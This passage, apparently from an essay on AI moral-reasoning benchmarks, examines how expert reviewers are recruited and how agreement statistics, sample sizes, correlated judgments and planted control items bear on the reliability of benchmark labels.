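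Three members of Thomas and colleagues' team independently audited each pair. The team says that all its human reviewers were coauthors and had experience with safety datasets and adversarial prompts (prompts meant to make a model misbehave). This experience helps them recognise harmful answers, but it is not training in moral philosophy.

For many of their pairs, that probably doesn't matter. In one published example, a person puts shampoo in a woman's coffee, and the edit changes the shampoo to sugar. In another, somebody lights a cigarette when getting into a taxi, and the edit changes this to when leaving it. Both edited cases count as acceptable. One could quibble that the woman might be diabetic or that smoke might drift back into the taxi, but an ethicist is no more likely to notice these possibilities than anyone else. Pairs like these resemble the weekday pair much more than the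 distance pair.

Mixing relevant and irrelevant changes also gives reviewers a reason to pay attention. If every pair is supposed to contain an irrelevant change, a tired reviewer can tick "irrelevant" each time and agree perfectly with the builder. With equal numbers of each, that reviewer would be wrong half the time. But this helps only if reviewers do not know the intended answer, and the main text does not specify whether the three auditors knew it.

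Authors who review their own items know exactly how the benchmark will score an answer, and they can fix an awkward sentence at once. However, an author who added "who works as a nurse" as an irrelevant detail will tend to read it as irrelevant. Authors also have an interest in approving their own items, since each one they reject has to be replaced.

In the limitations section of *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the edits reflect "researcher priors" and may miss unusual cases or cultural differences in moral reasoning. Replacing the authors with outside reviewers would not necessarily solve this problem, because reviewers from a similar background might share the same assumptions.

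### How recruitment shapes a panel

The simplest way to find an ethicist is to ask one you know, and the researchers who compared philosophers with laypeople did this. People in the same network often have the same teachers, read the same journals and find the same questions interesting. They may also know what result the researchers hope for.

One advantage of recruiting through networks is that the researcher knows who is answering. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses to online surveys may be fraudulent or inauthentic, and a study in which language models helped write up to 45% of submissions. These figures come from surveys of the general public, and a panel of paid experts may be more reliable. But a benchmark builder who recruits strangers online would still need a way to confirm that they are qualified and did the work themselves.

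Chiu and colleagues narrowed the panel further by assigning the editing to people who had already written high-quality rubrics. This is a reasonable way to get careful work, but it also favours experts who share the research team's idea of a good rubric, so anyone who thought the whole approach mistaken was unlikely to become an editor.

Experts could also decline any scenario they considered harmful. Nobody should have to review material they find distressing, but this option means that the experts who objected most strongly to a scenario may have had no influence on its rubric. The builder could at least publish how many experts declined each item and the reasons they gave.

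The panel is also narrow in language and training. Going by the published percentages, 47 of the 53 MoReBench experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A smaller part of the benchmark tests whether models can reason within a given moral theory. It uses five theories, those of Aristotle, Kant, Jeremy Bentham, Thomas Scanlon and David Gauthier. This list would be normal in an English-speaking philosophy department, but it includes nothing from Confucian, Buddhist or Islamic ethics. A reviewer trained in one of those traditions might have much to add about Anika's duties to her elders.

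Benchmarks could recruit reviewers from more countries. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's survey reached philosophers in 96 countries, compared with ten for MoReBench. It is unclear how much wider recruitment would change the labels, because the PhilPapers surveys provide little information about philosophers outside the analytic tradition.

The effect of gender is also hard to judge. If Chiu and colleagues had paired writers and editors at random, both would have been men for about 54% of rubrics. This could matter for a case like Anika's if men are less likely to notice pressure on women to do unpaid work. The researchers know who wrote each of the more than 23,000 criteria, so they could look for such differences in their data.

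None of the papers in the table reports which moral theories its reviewers favoured. If reviewers divide among the main theories as specialists in normative ethics did in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, two picked at random would favour the same theory about 39% of the time (0.50² for deontology + 0.33² for consequentialism + 0.17² for virtue ethics). Two reviewers from the same network would presumably do so more often.

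About one in ten randomly chosen pairs of reviewers would be two consequentialists. If both approved a label under which causing a harm and allowing it are morally equivalent, the builder could report perfect agreement on a label that most moral philosophers would reject. A consequentialist and a deontologist would probably disagree, and the builder would learn that the label is disputed.

Reviewers' religion may matter even more for some items. A random pair of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey would include no theist about two-thirds of the time. Such a pair might easily approve a label that treats the Sabbath as an ordinary day.

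A builder who can afford only two reviewers could therefore ask candidates about their moral theory and religion and pick two who differ. This takes only a short questionnaire, although candidates should be free to skip the question about religion. If both reviewers then approve a label, a shared moral theory is at least not the reason they agree.

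## What panel size and agreement figures can show

Benchmark papers usually support their labels by reporting how many people reviewed them and how often those people agreed. How much these figures show depends partly on arithmetic, which the papers rarely spell out. The review of MORPH-1K can illustrate this arithmetic. Two experts looked at 30 of the benchmark's 1,000 vignettes and almost always agreed that the added details were irrelevant.

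### Two approvals of one label

Suppose a share p of all ethicists would sign off on a certain label. If a benchmark builder picks k of them at random and they judge independently, the chance that all of them approve is:

P(all k approve) = pᵏ

The table applies this to three labels, which 40%, 20% and 5% of the profession would reject, respectively.

| Reviewers | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
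| 2 | 36% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 60% |

Two reviewers would both approve the near-consensus label 90% of the time and the contested one 36% of the time, so two approvals are only 2.5 times as likely for the near-consensus label. A builder who initially thought a label was equally likely to be either kind should be about 71% confident after two approvals that it is near-consensus, and about 91% confident after five.

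Agreement over a whole batch is better evidence. If all 30 labels had 60% support, two reviewers would disagree on about 14 of them on average, compared with about three if all had 95% support. So the 30 labels the MORPH-1K experts reviewed were probably not all contested, assuming the experts were typical of the profession. But both experts could easily have approved a few contested labels. If two of the 30 had only 60% support, there is a 59% chance that both experts approved at least one of those two.

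A large panel needs a rule that tolerates some dissent, because requiring unanimity would reject many labels that nearly all ethicists support. If 95% of ethicists would approve a label, a panel of ten would still reject it about 40% of the time under a unanimity rule.

### Panel sizes in nursing research

Nursing researchers have such rules. When they develop a questionnaire, they ask experts to rate how relevant each item is to what the questionnaire measures, usually on a four-point scale. An item's content validity index is the share of experts who give it one of the top two ratings.

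In 1986, Lynn proposed a standard that required unanimity from panels of fewer than six and an index of at least 0.78 from larger ones, according to *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Content Validity of a Modified Italian Version*, which applies it to a scale for assessing the risk of pressure injuries. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, suggested 0.78 for any panel of three or more. The two rules differ only for panels of five, where Lynn required all five to agree and Polit, Beck and Owen would accept four. Panels of three or four must be unanimous under either rule, because three out of four is only 0.75.

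The difference at five reviewers matters for a benchmark. Requiring four approvals out of five would pass 98% of labels with 95% support, but it would also pass 34% of labels with 60% support, which is hardly better than requiring two out of two. With ten reviewers, the 0.78 rule requires eight approvals. It would pass 99% of labels with 95% support and 17% of those with 60% support, so it would accept more of the first group and fewer of the second than a unanimous pair would.

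Advice on panel size varies. *Validating a theory of planned behavior questionnaire* notes that proposals range from two experts to 20, and recommends at least five and ideally ten. *Development and content validity of Diet Quality Index for Athletes (DQI-Athletes)* also recommends at least five, to limit agreement by chance, and says that panels rarely exceed ten. If each reviewer independently approved labels at random half the time, two reviewers would both approve a label 25% of the time, and five would all approve it 3% of the time. But ethicists are more likely to approve by default or share an assumption than to answer at random, and extra reviewers give less protection against that.

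A builder also has to say how the overall figure was calculated. *The content validity index* (Polit and Beck, 2006) found that nursing researchers used two methods without acknowledging the difference. Some reported the share of items that every expert endorsed, while others averaged the scores of all items. If ten reviewers each rejected a random 5% of labels, the average score would be 0.95, but only about 60% of the labels would have unanimous approval.

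The nursing rules only partly apply to moral benchmark items. A lone dissenter on a nursing panel may have an unusual idea of what the questionnaire is for, whereas a lone ethicist who rejects the label that distance is morally irrelevant may be a supporter of Kamm. The label would pass with nine approvals out of ten, which is reasonable if it means that most ethicists expect the same verdict. If it means that no major moral theory treats distance as morally relevant, the single rejection might be enough to refute it.

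### How 93% agreement produces a negative kappa

Suppose two reviewers judge 30 labels and each rejects a different one. They both approve the other 28, so their raw agreement is 28/30, or 93%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same approval rate but handed out approvals without regard to the item. Both reviewers approve 29 labels out of 30, so:

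Pₑ = (29/30)² + (1/30)² = 842/900

Raw agreement is 840/900, slightly less than the 842/900 expected by chance, so kappa is (840 − 842)/(900 − 842) = −2/58, or about −0.03. On the usual reading, the reviewers agreed no better than chance.

Small changes to this example have absurdly large effects.

| What the reviewers reject | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Undefined (0/0) |
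| One label, rejected by one reviewer | 97% | 0 |
| One label each, not the same one | 93% | −0.03 |
| The same label | 100% | 1 |

Statisticians have long known about this problem, which they call the kappa paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that it arises when raw agreement and chance agreement are both high, and that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case like the one above, in which the raters agree on only one of the two answers and kappa is negative. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one answer is correct for more than about 60% of items. A builder who has tried to write only good labels will usually be far above that percentage.

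A common remedy is Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. In the example, its estimate is 2 × (29/30) × (1/30), or 58/900, and AC1 is 0.93. Kappa and AC1 also differ in real data, though usually by less. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, pairs of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder agreed at least 88% of the time, and one pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients are not comparable, so a benchmark builder cannot apply kappa's verbal grades, such as "substantial", to AC1.

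AC1 looks more sensible here, but two people who ticked "approve" without reading, apart from one slip each, would also score 0.93. Kappa at least reflects that the reviewers never rejected the same label, but with only one rejection each, they had little opportunity to do so. The builder would do better to publish the counts behind the coefficients (28 labels approved by both reviewers, one rejected only by the first, one rejected only by the second, and none rejected by both) and describe the two disputed labels.

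The mix of items can also make kappa high. In an appendix to ProMoral-Bench, Thomas and colleagues report that three of the paper's six authors classified the 200 edited pairs, half of which were meant to reverse the verdict. The three agreed unanimously on 193 pairs (96.5%), with a three-rater kappa of 0.95. Raw agreement was only a few points higher than in the example above, but chance agreement was about 50% because the two answers were about equally common.

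All seven disagreements were about edits meant to reverse the verdict, such as changing "snail" to "mosquito" in a sentence about crushing one underfoot. The three never disagreed on the 100 pairs meant to preserve the verdict. If the set had contained only pairs of that kind, as most paired moral tests do, raw agreement would have been perfect and kappa undefined. The 0.95 is not independent evidence that the labels are right, because the people who agreed had created the pairs.

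### What a clean sample of 30 leaves open

A builder who has 30 vignettes reviewed wants to draw a conclusion about the other 970. Let f be the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark. If the builder picks n items at random and the reviewers recognise every fault, the chance of finding none is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is:

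f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 30 sampled items are clean, the upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence is 9.5%, or about 95 faulty items in 1,000. (Correcting for the sample being drawn from only 1,000 items lowers this to about 93.) The true number could be zero. The builder would need about 59 clean items to lower the limit to 5% and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

The MORPH-1K sample may have included faulty items, since Kilov and colleagues describe the agreement as "almost total". If one of the 30 items was faulty, the limit rises to about 15%.

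Stopping early can weaken the result further. Sequential sampling is sound when researchers fix the stopping rule in advance and calculate the limit for that rule, but it is less reliable if they stop when the results look good. Suppose the true fault rate is 9.5% and the reviewers check items in blocks of ten, stopping after the first block with no faults. Each block has a 37% chance of having no faults, so the reviewers have a 75% chance of stopping by item 30. Kilov and colleagues may well have used a stricter rule.

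The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If two reviewers each miss half the faults, independently of each other, together they catch 75% and the limit rises from 9.5% to about 13%. If they both miss the same half, they catch only 50% and the limit rises to 19%. If neither can recognize a certain kind of fault, such as an item overlooking a religious duty they have never heard of, even a large sample with no reported faults sets no limit on how common that kind is.

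### Reviewers who think alike

Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when reviewers' judgments are correlated. It assumes that every pair of reviewers has the same correlation r and that everyone's judgments vary by the same amount. The average of n such judgments is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent reviewers. The table shows how little extra numbers help.

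| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Adding reviewers can never make a panel equivalent to more than 1/r independent reviewers, which is two when the correlation r is 0.5. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent reviewers, so they are slightly better than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. This is another reason for a builder with a small budget to look for reviewers who differ.

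The correlation in the formula concerns departures from what the profession as a whole thinks. It measures how much more likely one reviewer is to approve a label that most ethicists would reject if the other has approved it. The increase could be large if both are consequentialists and the label treats causing harm and allowing it as equivalent. Two ethicists who both approve the weekday label probably do so because nearly everybody would, so their agreement doesn't count as correlation in this sense.

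Correlation between reviewers also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a label has broad support. If each of two reviewers approves with probability p and their votes have correlation r, the chance that both approve is p² + rp(1 − p). With r = 0.5, a label with 60% support gets both approvals 48% of the time instead of 36%, while a label with 95% support gets them 93% of the time instead of 90%. Two approvals are therefore less than twice as likely for the label with 95% support as for the one with 60%.

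Nobody seems to have measured r for ethicists judging irrelevance labels, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A benchmark builder cannot estimate r from two reviewers alone, because they could agree by both being right or by making the same mistake. Comparing their judgments with those of a larger and more varied panel on some of the same items would help.

### From wrong labels to wrong scores

Some faulty labels would be tolerable if they barely affected the results. Let m be the share of pairs that the benchmark mislabels, in the sense that the correct verdicts on the two versions differ. Let c be the share of those pairs on which a model rightly changes its answer, and let e be the share of the other pairs on which it wrongly does so. Its measured inconsistency is:

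measured inconsistency = m × c + (1 − m) × e

Suppose 9.5% of pairs are mislabelled, which is the upper limit, at 95% confidence, when a sample of 30 contains no errors. If a model correctly changes its answer on half of the mislabelled pairs and wrongly changes it on 5% of the others, its measured inconsistency is about 9.3% (4.75% + 4.5%). About half of that measured inconsistency is correct behaviour.

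The model also makes real mistakes that the benchmark doesn't count, because it gives the same answer to both versions of the other mislabelled pairs. These add another 4.75%, so its true error rate also happens to be 9.3%. The two rates differ for models that are better or worse at identifying when the varied feature matters, as the table shows with everything else kept the same.

| Share of mislabelled pairs on which the model rightly changes its answer | Measured inconsistency | True error rate |
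|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Half | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 13.1% | 5.5% |

The benchmark ranks these three models in exactly the wrong order.

The figures above assume the worst case. If only 2% of pairs were mislabelled, the model in the middle row would have a measured inconsistency of 5.9%, and about a sixth of that would be correct behaviour counted as inconsistent. But label errors matter more as models improve. If that model's error rate on correctly labelled pairs fell from 5% to 1% while the benchmark still mislabelled 9.5% of its pairs, its measured inconsistency would be 5.7%, and more than four-fifths of that would be correct behaviour. A builder comparing very consistent models may therefore be measuring mostly label errors.

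### Asking for the reasons

Annotators can agree on a label but disagree about why it is right. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this on 500 short items from the ETHICS dataset. Three annotators, from a pool of five, judged each item. For some types of item, they also chose the moral principles behind their judgment from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect.

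The annotators agreed on the final label 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755. They agreed much less about the principles. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of principles two annotators both chose by the number either chose. If one picks harm and respect, and the other picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one out of three, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday actions and 0.27 for items about excuses.

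These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. An annotator who picks only harm and one who picks both harm and respect may see the case in nearly the same way, yet their overlap is only 0.5. Machidon and colleagues accept that one act can be wrong for several reasons. The 88% also covers all 500 items, whereas the annotators chose principles for only some of them. In addition, people do not always know why they judged as they did.

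Annotators also answered a simpler question about the excuses, which is closer to an irrelevance label. They said whether each excuse was impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and two annotators gave the same answer 63% of the time. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". All three annotators rejected the excuse, but only two called it irrelevant to the toll. Every language model in the study also rejected it and classified it as morally wrong.

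The difference would matter if somebody edited the item so that the driver had borrowed the car with permission. Reviewers who thought the theft irrelevant to the toll would reject the new excuse for the same reason. Reviewers who had objected only to the theft would need a new reason to reject it, and might not find one. A benchmark builder who knew only that everyone had rejected the original excuse could not predict whether everyone would reject the new one.

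Reviewers' written reasons also help the builder detect correlation among them. If five ethicists approve a label and all five write that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, the builder has one argument to assess, and if it fails, all five approvals lose their support. Five different arguments would be harder to dismiss. Reviewers should write their reasons before they see anyone else's, since otherwise later reviewers may repeat what earlier ones wrote.

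### Planting faulty pairs

The simplest way to test whether reviewers can recognise a bad label is to mix control items, which are pairs with deliberately wrong labels, in with the real ones. The builder then counts how many of the control items the reviewers reject.

In one version of the $200 case, for example, a charity could already have paid for the stranger's treatment. The employee plainly has no duty to pay for it again, so a reviewer who approves the label "irrelevant" was not reading carefully. A harder control might mention in the middle of a long paragraph that the stranger has refused the treatment.

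If a reviewer catches all of 20 randomly chosen controls, the builder can be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch at least 86% of similar faults (0.05^(1/20) = 0.86). The 9.5% upper limit on the fault rate from a clean sample of 30 would rise to only about 11%. With ten controls, the lower bound on the detection rate is 74% and the upper limit on the fault rate is about 13%. The adjusted limits are rough because each combines two uncertain estimates.

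The main weakness is that the planted faults may not be similar to the undiscovered ones. The builder can plant only known faults, and most of these will be easier to spot. A reviewer who notices that a charity has paid may still overlook the connection between Anika's nursing job and her relatives.

Benchmark builders can use disputed features as a more demanding control. For example, they can check whether a reviewer mentions that, on one serious view, distance matters morally, without having to decide whether Kamm, who defends that view, or Singer, who rejects it, is right. This tests knowledge of the literature, which is much of the reason for hiring an ethicist, and it would help identify two reviewers with the same gaps in their knowledge.

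The builder should include some plainly correct labels too, such as the weekday label, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score on the controls.

Reviewers should know that some pairs are controls, but not which ones. Adding 20 controls would increase the workload by two-thirds for someone reviewing 30 pairs, but by only about 7% for someone reviewing 300.
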